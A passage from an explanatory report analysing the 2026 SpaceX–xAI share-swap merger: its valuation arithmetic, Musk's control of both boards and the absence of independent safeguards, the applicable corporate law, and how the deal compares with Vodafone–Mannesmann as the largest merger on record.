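The calculation also depends on which common shares are included. SpaceX had granted Musk 200 million restricted Class B shares on 13 January. He could vote them at once, but they vest in instalments as SpaceX's market value passes milestones from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, and only if the company also establishes a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars.

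| SpaceX on 30 January 2026 | Shares (millions) | Value at $526.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares, without Musk's restricted shares | 458.9 | $241.6 billion |
| Preferred shares, converted at ten to one | 1,346.7 | $709.1 billion |
| Options | 97.0 | $51.1 billion |
| Stock units | 14.8 | $7.8 billion |
| **Fully diluted total** | **1,917.3** | **$1,009.6 billion** |
| Musk's restricted shares | 200.0 | $105.3 billion |
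| **Total with restricted shares** | **2,117.3** | **$1,115.0 billion** |

The first total is close to $1 trillion and the second is not, so the reported valuation almost certainly excluded Musk's restricted shares. The first total is still about $10 billion above $1 trillion, partly because it doesn't subtract exercise prices. Option holders would have to pay SpaceX roughly $5 billion for their shares, and deducting that leaves about $1,005 billion.

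A later share count supports the conversion rate. On 1 May SpaceX had 12,535 million shares after the split, or 2,507 million before it, treating its preferred stock as converted. The January shares (including Musk's), the 443 million issued in the merger and another 60 million that Musk received in March add up to 2,509 million. Buybacks and new awards easily explain the small difference.

### Where SpaceX's price came from

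The insider sale that valued SpaceX at $800 billion took place in December 2025, at $421 a share according to press reports. At that price, the same fully diluted count of 1,917 million shares gives $807 billion, which is consistent with the $800 billion valuation.

The option figures in SpaceX's accounts provide a separate check on the share price. At the end of 2025, options covered 496 million post-split shares at an average exercise price of $10.18, and exercising them all would have produced a gain of $37.2 billion. This implies a share value of $85.12, or about $426 before the split. But the total includes xAI options restated as options on SpaceX stock. If the accountants valued those at the Series E price, and the number of xAI options had changed little by the end of January, the SpaceX options alone imply a pre-split share price of almost exactly $421.

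The merger price was 25 percent higher than the December price, set less than two months earlier. The December price was about twice what SpaceX had used in September, when it agreed to pay the satellite company EchoStar partly in shares for radio spectrum. The prospectus gives the price of those shares as $42.40 and describes it as unadjusted for the May split. This appears to be a mistake, because SpaceX bought back stock from its staff in 2025 at a split-adjusted average of about $37. The $42.40 is probably split-adjusted too, which makes the EchoStar price $212 before the split. On that basis, SpaceX's valuation of its own shares rose to about two and a half times its September level in five months.

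Revenue from rockets and satellites grew much more slowly, rising 36 percent in 2025. Investors may have had good reasons to pay more, including the approaching IPO, but the price in private sales was weak evidence of what a wide market would pay. Some of the buyers were also insiders. During 2025, Musk's trust bought $1.4 billion of common stock from current and former employees, and SpaceX bought back another $0.5 billion.

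The merger agreement gives share prices of $526.59 for SpaceX and $75.46 for xAI, but no valuation method. The SpaceX price may have been calculated from the xAI price and the exchange ratio of 0.1433. Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives $526.59 to the nearest cent, though any SpaceX price from $526.41 to $526.77 would have given a ratio that rounds to 0.1433.

That would be quite a coincidence if the parties had set the SpaceX price first. More likely, they took xAI's price from Series E, aimed to value SpaceX at about $1 trillion, rounded the resulting ratio to four decimal places, and used it to calculate the SpaceX share price of $526.59. If so, the share price is a less precise measure of SpaceX's value than it appears.

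### What the December price would have changed

Because only SpaceX's share price had risen since the companies' last share sales, xAI shareholders received fewer SpaceX shares for each xAI share than they would have at the earlier prices.

| Assumption | SpaceX share | xAI share | Ratio | xAI holders' part of the combined company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger terms | $526.59 | $75.46 | 0.1433 | 19.7% |
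| SpaceX at its December price | $421.00 | $75.46 | 0.1792 | 23.5% |
| SpaceX at its September price, xAI at its Series D price | $212.00 | $36.56 | 0.1725 | 22.8% |
| xAI at half its Series E price | $526.59 | $37.73 | 0.0717 | 10.9% |

The last column uses fully diluted share counts that exclude Musk's restricted SpaceX shares and the xAI shares SpaceX already owned. Including the restricted shares would lower xAI holders' stake under the merger terms to 18.2 percent.

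At the December price, an investor with 10,000 xAI shares would have received 1,792 SpaceX shares, 359 more than under the actual terms. xAI's holders as a group would have owned 3.8 percentage points more of the combined company, worth about $47 billion at the merger's valuation. The actual terms favored SpaceX shareholders with little or no xAI stock. Anyone who owned the same percentage of both companies would have kept that percentage of the combined company at any exchange ratio.

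Staff who took cash were unaffected, because their $75.46 came from xAI's price alone.

Compared with the companies' last prices, then, the terms favoured SpaceX's shareholders. They could still have been a bad deal for them if $75.46 was far too much for an xAI share. If xAI was worth half its Series E price and SpaceX its full trillion, a fair swap would have given xAI's holders about 11 percent of the combined company instead of nearly 20, as the bottom row of the table shows.

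### Was xAI worth $250 billion?

The best financial evidence comes from SpaceX's restated accounts, which show the AI segment's results, including X's, back to 2023.

| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Research and development | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $5.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
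| Operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

(The 2023 loss includes a $3.8 billion write-down of intangible assets.)

There is a strong case that the price was too high. At $250 billion, xAI was valued at 78 times its 2025 revenue. That revenue was only 8 percent higher than in 2023, when nearly all of it must have come from X, since the AI company began operations that March. Research spending more than quadrupled in a year, and the operating loss roughly quadrupled. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was 13 percent higher than a year earlier, but the loss had grown from $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion.

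The data centres also account for little of the price. The segment's capital spending from 2023 to 2025 totalled $18.8 billion, less than a tenth of the $250 billion. Most of the price was for future profits that xAI might earn from its models and from X.

A contribution analysis, which compares what each side brings to a merger with what it gets, also suggests that the terms favored xAI. xAI brought 17 percent of the combined 2025 revenue and no operating profit, but its shareholders received almost 20 percent of the company. xAI also accounted for 61 percent of the group's capital spending that year, so SpaceX's shareholders were taking on most of the cost of its expansion.

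But SpaceX was expensive too. Its $1 trillion valuation was 65 times the 2025 revenue of its rocket and satellite businesses. At the same multiple, xAI would be worth $207 billion, about a sixth less than the merger price. In a share swap, overpricing xAI harms SpaceX's shareholders less if SpaceX's own shares are also overpriced. xAI compares less well on profit and growth, since SpaceX's older businesses earned $3.8 billion before interest and tax and were growing faster.

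xAI's 2025 loss also looks smaller if one leaves out depreciation, pay in stock and restructuring costs. It falls from $6.4 billion to about $1.2 billion. This flatters the business, though, because depreciation is the cost of its data centres spread over several years, and xAI has to keep buying new equipment to stay competitive.

The strongest evidence for either company's valuation is the $19.2 billion that xAI had raised in its Series E by 30 January. Those investors paid cash for new shares, many of them only weeks before the merger. A shareholder who thought xAI was worth half as much would have to explain why these investors were willing to pay twice that valuation.

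Still, the Series E price is an imperfect measure of the whole company's value. The round covered less than 9 percent of xAI's fully diluted shares, and one of the buyers was Tesla, which Musk also runs. Series E holders also had the right to be paid $75.46 per share before common shareholders received anything, so multiplying the Series E price by the total number of shares treats the common stock as equally safe.

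Later contracts make xAI's data centres look more valuable than they did from its 2025 accounts. In May, SpaceX signed a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic pays a reduced rate in May and June, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If the contract lasts that long, the full-rate payments will total about $44 billion. A year at the full rate would add $15 billion to the segment's revenue, which would make xAI's $250 billion valuation about 14 times revenue instead of 78.

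However, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so most of the $44 billion is not guaranteed. The contract also came three months after the merger, so it can't explain the price unless the parties already expected to find such a customer. And it supports the value of xAI's chips more than the value of Grok, since the customer competes with Grok.

SpaceX's option to buy Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, is another possible comparison. The agreement, signed in April, values Cursor at $60 billion, nearly a quarter of xAI's price. But SpaceX negotiated that value itself and would pay in its own shares, so the option is weak evidence of what an independent cash buyer would have paid for xAI.

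The evidence supports $250 billion as xAI's latest private price, but gives much less support to the idea that xAI could earn enough to justify that price. Because Musk controls both companies, the exchange ratio is weaker evidence of their relative value than one negotiated by independent companies.

SpaceX's accounts contain no independent estimate of xAI's value. A company that buys an unrelated business normally has to estimate the value of that business's assets and record any excess in the price as *goodwill*. If the business later proves to be worth less, the buyer has to write the goodwill down. Under the rules for companies under common control, SpaceX carried over xAI's existing book values and recorded no new goodwill, so it has none from this merger to write down if the price was too high. The $250 billion therefore never appeared on SpaceX's balance sheet, where total assets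 at the end of 2025, including xAI's, were $92 billion.

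## Who approved the terms when Elon Musk controlled both companies?

Elon Musk approved the merger for xAI as its only director and signed the contract as its president. SpaceX's board, which Musk chairs, approved it unanimously. Shareholders of both companies also had to agree, but Musk had enough votes to decide the result at SpaceX alone. The contract did not require a separate vote by shareholders independent of him.

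| | xAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Its sole director | All directors |
| Shareholder approval | Majority of all votes, and majority of the preferred stock's votes | Majority of all votes |
| Separate vote without Musk | Not required | Not required |
| Signature | Elon Musk, president | Bret Johnsen, chief financial officer |

### The two boards

SpaceX's merger agreement mentions xAI's "sole director" without naming the person. It must have been Musk, who, according to SpaceX's prospectus, sat on xAI's board until the merger.

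SpaceX had at least six directors when the companies signed on 31 January. They included Musk; Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president; Antonio Gracias, who runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners; Donald Harrison, a Google executive; and the venture capitalists Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. Two more directors joined in February, too late to vote on the agreement. The contract does not say whether Musk took part in SpaceX's vote.

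Before the IPO, SpaceX's board classed Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek as independent under Nasdaq rules. Those rules concern a director's ties to SpaceX, so meeting them doesn't show that the three were neutral between SpaceX and xAI. Jurvetson had spent 11 years on Tesla's board, and Nosek, like Musk, co-founded PayPal. But Harrison's employer had invested in SpaceX and competes with xAI, so it had good reason to want a low price for xAI.

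Gracias had a direct financial interest in xAI, which has $20.2 billion of equipment leases with his firm, Valor. xAI was losing money, and the merger put a much stronger company behind it. But Valor's funds owned about 4 percent of SpaceX on 1 May, so they stood to lose if SpaceX paid too much for xAI.

Johnsen signed for SpaceX and for the two Nevada companies it used in the merger. Musk signed for xAI, and he has had the main say over Johnsen's pay, in consultation with Shotwell.

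Each company had its own lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026) reported that Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI and Gibson Dunn advised SpaceX. The two partners who led xAI's legal team had handled several deals for Musk's companies since 2024.

### The shareholder votes

On 1 May, three months after the merger, Musk owned about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares, not counting his options and unearned restricted shares. He controlled 85.1 percent of the votes because most of his stock was Class B.

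Based on the share counts in the two documents, Musk held an estimated 81 percent of SpaceX's votes in January, before the merger. The estimate assumes that every Class B share SpaceX issued for xAI stock went to him, and that he acquired no others apart from a stock award in March. Without the 200 million restricted shares that SpaceX had granted him 18 days before the signing, he would have had about 77 percent. Either figure was more than enough to approve the merger.

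The two companies were treated as being under common control, which implies that Musk also had a majority of the votes at xAI. The additional vote of preferred shareholders may not have protected outside investors. xAI had 750 million high-vote Series A shares and about 1,291 million low-vote preferred shares from later rounds. If each Series A share had at least twice the votes of a later one, the Series A holders could have approved the merger for all the preferred stock without the support of any later investors.

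The approvals probably came as written consents from the largest holders, since two days left hardly any time to call shareholder meetings.

### Why the ratio mattered to Musk

The exchange ratio matters to a controller only if they own different percentages of the two companies. A controller who owns a larger percentage of the target than of the buyer gains from a higher ratio, at the expense of the buyer's other shareholders.

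In the earlier example, Alder has 80 million shares and buys Birch, which has 100 million, and the two are worth $1 billion together. If one person owns 40 percent of Alder and 60 percent of Birch, that person would own 44 percent of the combined company at a ratio of 0.2. Raising the ratio to 0.25 changes the result as follows.

| Value of holdings after the merger | Ratio of 0.20 | Ratio of 0.25 |
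|---|---|---|
| Controller | $440.0 million | $447.6 million |
| Alder's other shareholders | $480.0 million | $457.1 million |
| Birch's other shareholders | $80.0 million | $95.2 million |

The higher ratio moves $38.1 million from Alder's shareholders as a group to Birch's. The controller gains $7.6 million, or 20 percent of that, because the controller's stake in Birch is 20 percentage points larger than the stake in Alder.

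Even a small difference between Musk's stakes in SpaceX and xAI could have been worth billions to him. If SpaceX had entered the merger at its December share price, xAI's holders would have received shares in the combined company worth about $47 billion more. Musk would have gained about $4.7 billion from that change for every ten percentage points by which his stake in xAI exceeded his stake in SpaceX, and he would have lost money if his SpaceX stake was the larger one.

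The ownership table in the prospectus starts after the merger, so it does not show whether Musk owned a larger share of SpaceX or of xAI. His 42 percent of the combined company is roughly an average of his two earlier stakes, with SpaceX weighted about four times as heavily as xAI. To reach that average, he would have needed about 52 percent of xAI if he had owned 40 percent of SpaceX, or about 36 percent if he had owned 44 percent of SpaceX. It is therefore unclear whether a higher ratio would have made him richer or poorer.

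Musk also had interests that did not depend on the exchange ratio. The merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's money, and his high-vote xAI stock became high-vote SpaceX stock.

### Was there an independent check on the price?

Companies often use three safeguards when a controller is on both sides of a deal. A special committee of independent directors can negotiate the terms and reject them. An investment bank can give a fairness opinion, which states whether the price is financially fair to shareholders. The other shareholders can vote on the deal separately from the controller.

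*The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), an article on the directors' and officers' liability blog The D&O Diary, cites the columnist Matt Levine's comparison with a public-company merger. A merger of two public companies under Musk would ordinarily involve a committee, outside advisers, fairness opinions and full disclosure, and would probably still draw a lawsuit. Because SpaceX and xAI were private, they could agree on a price, close the deal and then tell their investors.

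Neither the merger agreement nor the related-party section of SpaceX's prospectus mentions a special committee, a fairness opinion or an independent valuation for the merger. SpaceX may have used one of these safeguards without disclosing it, but it would have had good reason to disclose one if it wanted to reassure IPO investors about a $250 billion purchase from its own chief executive. SpaceX and Tesla both formed special committees when they later considered merging, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

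SpaceX was used to getting outside valuations of its shares to price stock options. One in October 2025 put a share at $212, about 40 percent of the merger price. Valuations for options tend to be cautious, and investors paid about twice that amount in December, so the October figure does not show that the merger price was wrong.

The contract also has few of the protections a buyer would normally want. xAI gave SpaceX formal assurances about its legal existence, its share capital and its authority to make the deal, but none about its accounts, debts or lawsuits. Those assurances ended at closing. Two days later, Bloomberg described mounting regulatory scrutiny of xAI after its chatbot spread sexualized images. Musk knew xAI's position because he ran it, but an independent buyer would probably have asked for more in writing.

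### What Texas and Nevada law require

Texas law mainly governs the merger agreement, but directors' duties generally depend on where their company is incorporated. SpaceX is a Texas corporation and xAI was a Nevada one, so a SpaceX shareholder who objected would look to Texas law and an xAI shareholder to Nevada law.

The D&O Diary probably overstates how much sending key approvals through the two new Nevada companies could have reduced Musk's legal risk. It describes Musk as their majority shareholder, but according to the merger agreement, SpaceX owned both outright. xAI was already a Nevada corporation, so Nevada law would have governed its directors' duties even without the new companies.

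Nevada law presumes that directors act properly and generally holds them liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. As the D&O Diary explains, a recent amendment also defines a controlling shareholder's duty narrowly. The controller must not use undue influence to make directors breach their duties in a way that gives the controller a material benefit other shareholders do not share.

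An xAI investor would have had trouble meeting that test, since every xAI share converted at the same ratio. The investor could still have argued that a low price for xAI benefited Musk as an owner of SpaceX. Nevada law gives a conflicted deal extra protection if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, but xAI could not have formed such a committee with Musk as its only director.

Texas has a similar presumption in section 21.419 of its Business Organizations Code. A shareholder must overcome it and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The section covers listed companies and others that opt in. SpaceX was not yet listed in January, so the section would protect the directors' decision only if it had already opted in.

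Under a separate Texas provision, a director's interest in a contract does not by itself make the contract invalid if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. Good-faith approval by shareholders, or proof that the contract was fair to the company, can have the same effect. The SpaceX board's unanimous vote would help the company if the directors other than Musk were disinterested and well informed.

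Delaware law can be stricter, and many large US companies are incorporated there. Its courts may review whether the process and price of a controller's deal meet the "entire fairness" standard if independent directors or the other shareholders have not properly approved it.

*SpaceX & xAI*, an article on the corporate governance blog The Race to the Bottom, compares the merger with Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity. Tesla shareholders accused Musk of pushing the board to bail out his investment in SolarCity. Musk won the case in Delaware in 2022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision a year later. So a stricter test would not necessarily have made the xAI merger unlawful, but SpaceX might have had to explain in court how it arrived at the price.

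### Which regulators had to clear it?

The merger agreement allowed for filings under antitrust and foreign investment laws, and for a possible notice to the US agency that oversees contractors with access to classified information. It did not specify which of these filings the companies had to make.

US antitrust law normally requires companies to report a large merger in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days. Mergers between companies that the same person already controls through a majority of the voting stock are exempt. This exemption is probably why SpaceX and xAI could close two days after signing.

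The exemption for companies with the same controlling owner would also explain why Tesla had to wait longer for approval of its much smaller investment. Musk runs Tesla but owned only about 20 percent of it in November 2025, so the exemption would not have applied.

### Objections and lawsuits

No lawsuit challenging the merger appears to have become public. In its first quarterly report as a listed company, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for probable legal losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes cases about content moderation, privacy and patents. These cases show some of the legal costs that came with xAI and X, but none challenges the exchange ratio or how the boards approved it.

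An earlier Delaware lawsuit touches on Musk's conflicts of interest over AI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025) reported that pension funds and other Tesla shareholders had sued over alleged insider trading, the purchase of Twitter and Musk's AI projects outside Tesla. Ten months before the SpaceX merger, Musk and other Tesla directors asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the claims "a laundry list of disagreements".

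The main public complaint about the merger concerns what SpaceX disclosed afterwards. On 16 June, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group complained that the prospectus did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

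SOC argued that these events might have called for an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth the amount recorded in the accounts. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company. The prospectus warned in general terms about leadership turnover and staff departures in the AI business.

SOC owned no SpaceX stock, and most of the departures it described came after the companies had agreed on a price. Its letter is therefore weak evidence of whether $250 billion was fair in January. It is more relevant to whether people buying shares in June knew enough about the business SpaceX had bought.

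Suing over the merger has become harder since the IPO because SpaceX's new bylaws require shareholders to own at least 3 percent of the company before they can sue its directors on its behalf. At the IPO price, that stake is worth about $53 billion. The prospectus's ownership table lists only one holder besides Musk above that level: Valor, through the funds that Gracias runs. Smaller shareholders could in principle join together to reach 3 percent.

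The bylaws also send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer them there. They ban class actions as well. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reported that lawyers expect challenges to these untested rules. A shareholder suing over the merger now would have to comply with the rules or persuade a court that they do not apply to a deal from before the IPO.

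### How the merger changed Musk's pay

Musk had a large performance award at each company, and the merger changed both. The share numbers below are post-split.

SpaceX's award consists of one billion restricted shares tied to market-value targets and a colony on Mars. SpaceX changed the targets because of the merger. The prospectus calls the targets "equitably adjusted", but its account of the award gives only the new figures.

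SpaceX took over xAI's award and changed the first instalment from 1 percent of xAI at a required value of $213 billion to 0.20 percent of the combined company at $1.065 trillion. The instalment was still worth $2.13 billion at its target, because SpaceX cut the percentage to a fifth and raised the required value fivefold, in line with xAI's share of the combined value.

If SpaceX used the same method for its own award, it raised each target by a quarter, because the merger made the company a quarter more valuable. The targets would then have run from $400 billion to $6 trillion before the increase and from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion after it. The increase would stop Musk from getting closer to his targets simply by adding xAI to SpaceX.

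xAI had already reached its first target before the merger, so Musk received 25,172,695 SpaceX Class A shares. They were worth about $2.65 billion at the merger price. On 23 March, SpaceX cancelled those shares along with the rest of the award. It replaced them with 302,072,285 restricted Class B shares in 12 instalments, each almost exactly the size of the one he had already earned.

To earn the new shares, Musk must get SpaceX's market value to a series of targets from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, and SpaceX must complete data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Its two main data centres in Memphis together provide about one gigawatt, a hundred-thousandth of that amount. In his February memo, Musk proposed adding 100 gigawatts in orbit each year, a thousandth of the required amount.

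Musk therefore gave up $2.65 billion of stock he had already earned, and the new condition makes the rest of the award much harder to earn. If he meets every target, the replacement shares would be worth $31.8 billion at the merger price, and more at the higher SpaceX value the targets require.

Musk can already vote the new shares, which carry ten votes each, though he may never earn them. But they added less than one percentage point to his voting power because he already had a large majority.

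## Why did the deal pass Vodafone–Mannesmann as the largest merger?

SpaceX's purchase of xAI was worth about $250 billion, roughly $47 billion (23 percent) more than Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of Mannesmann in 2000. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, took the Mannesmann figure from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs one of the main databases of mergers and acquisitions.

SpaceX and Vodafone both paid in their own shares, at a time when investors were paying very high prices for shares in companies tied to a new technology. Neither deal would have set a record if share prices had been somewhat lower on the day.

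### Deal value and combined value

LSEG's comparison uses the deal value. Several reports instead compared Mannesmann's $203 billion with the $1.25 trillion combined value of SpaceX and xAI, including one in The Middle Market and National Technology News' *SpaceX acquires xAI in $1.25tn merger ahead of planned stock market flotation*. In the Texas Lawbook's *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, Philyaw and Curriden (2026) went further and compared the $1.25 trillion with the $1.20 trillion total for all 1,713 deals in the publication's 2025 database. The purchase of xAI was worth about a fifth of that total. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) correctly gave $1.25 trillion as the value of the enlarged company.

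The mixed comparison makes the new deal look six times as large as the old one. Based on the final terms of their merger, Vodafone and Mannesmann were together worth roughly $360 billion, so SpaceX and xAI were about three and a half times as large by combined value.

The SpaceX–xAI merger is larger than Vodafone–Mannesmann by both price and combined value, but combined value is a poor way to rank deals because it depends mostly on the size of the buyer. In the first half of 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor for roughly $60 billion, a deal listed in Cyprus Mail's *Global M&A hits record $2.8 trillion in first half of 2026* (2026). Even if SpaceX's value had not risen since the February merger, the combined value of SpaceX and Cursor would have been about $1.31 trillion. Ranking by combined value would therefore place the Cursor purchase above the xAI merger, even though Cursor's price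 was less than a quarter of xAI's.

The same confusion affects older entries in such rankings. SmartRoom's *The 30 Largest Mergers in History (Ranked by Deal Value)* puts the 2015 merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont at $130 billion, but that was roughly the combined value of both companies.

### How Vodafone bought Mannesmann

Mannesmann began as a maker of steel pipes in 1890. By 1999 it also owned engineering and car-parts businesses and controlled D2, the largest mobile network in Germany, and Omnitel, the second largest in Italy. Vodafone AirTouch, a British mobile company, already held minority stakes in both networks. In October 1999 Mannesmann agreed to buy Orange, a British rival of Vodafone.

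On Sunday 14 November, Vodafone privately offered 43.7 of its own shares for each Mannesmann share, a bid that CNNfn's *Mannesmann rejects bid* (1999) valued at $106 billion. Mannesmann's managers turned it down. Five days later Vodafone made a hostile bid, taking its offer directly to Mannesmann's shareholders. Vodafone AirTouch's *Intended Offer to Mannesmann Shareholders* (1999) proposed 53.7 Vodafone shares for each Mannesmann share, worth 54 percent more than Mannesmann's share price in mid-October. Vodafone called the offer final.

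| Date | Vodafone shares per Mannesmann share | Value per Mannesmann share | Value of Mannesmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1999 | 43.7 | €203 | €103 billion |
| 19 November 1999 | 53.7 | €240 | €124 billion |
| 23 December 1999 | 53.7 | €266.40 | about €138 billion |
| 3 February 2000 | 58.9646 | €350.50 | €181.4 billion |
| 17 February 2000 | 58.9646 | about €310 | about €160 billion |

Vodafone AirTouch announced that its shareholders had approved the offer on 24 January, with more than 98 percent of the votes cast before the meeting in favour. Eurofound's *Mannesmann agrees on friendly takeover by Vodafone* (2000) reports that Mannesmann's managers agreed to negotiate when it became clear that the hostile bid might succeed. The last talks took place at Mannesmann's headquarters in Düsseldorf. Walker's *Vodafone and Mannesmann* (2000) describes how the head of the Hong Kong group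 Hutchison Whampoa, which owned 8 percent of Mannesmann, tried to broker an agreement there on the evening of 2 February.

The two companies announced an agreement the next day, one day short of 26 years before SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI. Vodafone AirTouch's *Agreement on Terms for a Merger with Mannesmann* (2000) raised the offer to 58.9646 shares and gave Mannesmann's shareholders 49.5 percent of the combined group, up from 47.2 percent under the November terms. The final deal was therefore friendly, although Reuters and others still describe the takeover as hostile.

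By 9 February, holders of about 60 percent of Mannesmann's shares had accepted the offer, and Vodafone declared it unconditional. Acceptances had reached 98.62 percent when the offer closed in March, according to Vodafone AirTouch's *Final Results of Offer for Mannesmann* (2000).

The European Commission cleared the takeover only on 12 April. Vodafone could take control before then because in December it had dropped European approval as a condition of its offer. The Commission required Vodafone to sell Orange, because it already had a British network, and to open its networks to competitors for three years, as CNNfn's *EU clears Vodafone deal* (2000) reported. France Telecom bought Orange later that year for $46 billion.

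The takeover took five months from the first approach to European clearance, compared with two days from signing to closing for SpaceX and xAI.

### Why the old record has several prices

Most published figures for the Mannesmann deal range from $180 billion to $203 billion. UNCTAD (2000), the United Nations trade and development body, put it at $180 billion in December 2000. Its World Investment Report gave $202.8 billion the following year. Goldman Sachs, which advised Vodafone, says "more than US$190 billion".

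Vodafone's share price explains part of the spread in reported values. Once the companies had agreed on 58.9646 Vodafone shares for each Mannesmann share, the value of the offer changed daily with Vodafone's share price. At the closing price of 368.5 pence on 3 February, Mannesmann was worth €181.4 billion. Vodafone AirTouch's *Offer For Mannesmann Convertible Bonds* (2000) gives a price of 322.5 pence two weeks later, when the same terms were worth only about €160 billion. Reports of the European clearance in April gave $172 billion or $173 billion.

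The exchange rate also matters, because Vodafone's shares traded in pounds, Mannesmann's in euros, and the rankings are in dollars. A euro was worth about $1.03 when Vodafone first approached Mannesmann in November 1999 and slightly less than a dollar in February 2000. The agreed €181.4 billion therefore comes to about $187 billion at the November rate and a little under $180 billion at the February rate.

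Which shares are counted also makes a small difference. At €350.50 per share, €181.4 billion corresponds to about 517.5 million Mannesmann shares, roughly 10 million more than were in issue in March. The extra shares were probably those that holders of convertible bonds could claim, so this count resembles the fully diluted one behind xAI's $250 billion.

None of this explains the $202.8 billion figure. Converting the agreed terms to dollars would produce it only if a euro had been worth $1.12. The difference is probably Mannesmann's net debt, meaning what it owed minus its cash. *Successful Acquisition Examples*, a guide from the software company DealRoom, says that Mannesmann's shares were worth about $183 billion and that the higher figure includes net debt. A buyer takes on the target's debts, so many rankings count them as part of the price.

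The $203 billion that Reuters quoted is almost certainly UNCTAD's 2001 figure, rounded. UNCTAD credited that figure to Thomson Financial Securities Data, whose database LSEG now owns.

If DealRoom is right about the debt, LSEG's comparison slightly understated the new deal's size relative to Mannesmann. The $250 billion for xAI covers only its shares, not its debt. Philyaw and Curriden call the combined $1.25 trillion an "enterprise valuation", a term that normally includes debt, but the share counts in the merger agreement account for the whole sum. Measured by shares alone, xAI's price was about 37 percent higher than Mannesmann's, not 23 percent.

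### The five largest deals

| Deal | Announced | Value when announced | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX – xAI | 2026 | $250 billion | Shares, with cash for some staff | Closed 2026 |
| Vodafone – Mannesmann | 1999, final terms 2000 | $202.8 billion | Shares | Closed 2000 |
| AOL – Time Warner | 2000 | $164.7 billion | Shares | Closed 2001 |
| Pfizer – Allergan | 2015 | about $160 billion | Mostly shares | Abandoned 2016 |
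| Verizon – Vodafone's stake in Verizon Wireless | 2013 | $128.7 billion | Cash and shares | Closed 2014 |

The values come from several providers, which may treat debt differently. The Mannesmann figure is the final price, including debt, rather than the first bid. The AOL figure comes from the Institute for Mergers, Acquisitions and Alliances, as published in Statista's *Largest merger and acquisition (M&A) transactions in North America*. 24/7 Wall St. (2021) took the Verizon figure from another database, Mergerstat. The Pfizer–Allergan figure comes from the companies themselves.

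AOL, an internet provider, announced its purchase of the media group Time Warner in January 2000, while Vodafone was still pursuing Mannesmann. The reported price of this deal also varies by source. DealRoom gives about $165 billion at the announcement and $182 billion at completion a year later. AOL's shares fell sharply in between, so the higher figure more likely includes Time Warner's debt than reflects a real increase. AOL and Time Warner were together worth nearly $350 billion, almost as much as Vodafone and Mannesmann combined.

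Rankings of completed deals exclude the Pfizer–Allergan merger because the two companies called it off after the US Treasury tightened the rules on companies that move their tax residence abroad.

Only Verizon paid a large part of its price in cash. A buyer can pay only as much cash as it has or can borrow, but it can issue as many shares as its own shareholders and the target's will accept. The largest deals therefore tend to come when share prices are highest.

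### What share prices made possible in 2000

Between November 1999 and February 2000, the value of Vodafone's bid rose from €124 billion to €181.4 billion, mostly because Vodafone's share price rose by 29 percent. Vodafone also increased the number of shares it offered by about 10 percent. If the share price had stayed at November's 285 pence, the final terms would have valued Mannesmann at about €140 billion. This is less than AOL had agreed to pay for Time Warner a few weeks earlier, so the AOL deal would probably have held the record.

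Investors were paying these prices for fast-growing businesses that were still modest in size. Mannesmann and Orange together had earned roughly €3.4 billion in 1998 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), and the final offer was more than 50 times that. Vodafone could afford it because its own shares were also expensive. At 368.5 pence a share, the company was worth about £114 billion, almost 14 times its annual revenue.

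Prices like these did not last. Vodafone later wrote down the value of what it had bought, and AOL wrote down $99 billion in 2002, as Cyran recalls in *SpaceX's $1.25 trln deal risks burn-up on re-entry*. Companies had less to pay with once their shares were cheaper, and their shareholders had seen how badly the two largest share swaps turned out.

Share prices eventually recovered, and by the 2020s several companies were worth far more than $203 billion. But breaking the record required buying one of them, and very few buyers were large enough. Competition authorities would probably have resisted a merger between two companies that large in the same industry. The largest deal of 2019, the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of its rival Celgene, cost $93.5 billion (Fortune, 2019), less than half the record.

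### What private valuations made possible in 2026

The purchase of xAI avoided most of these obstacles. SpaceX needed little cash, and Musk had enough votes there to approve the deal. Private investors had also already valued xAI very highly, so the deal could be large even though the company had little revenue.

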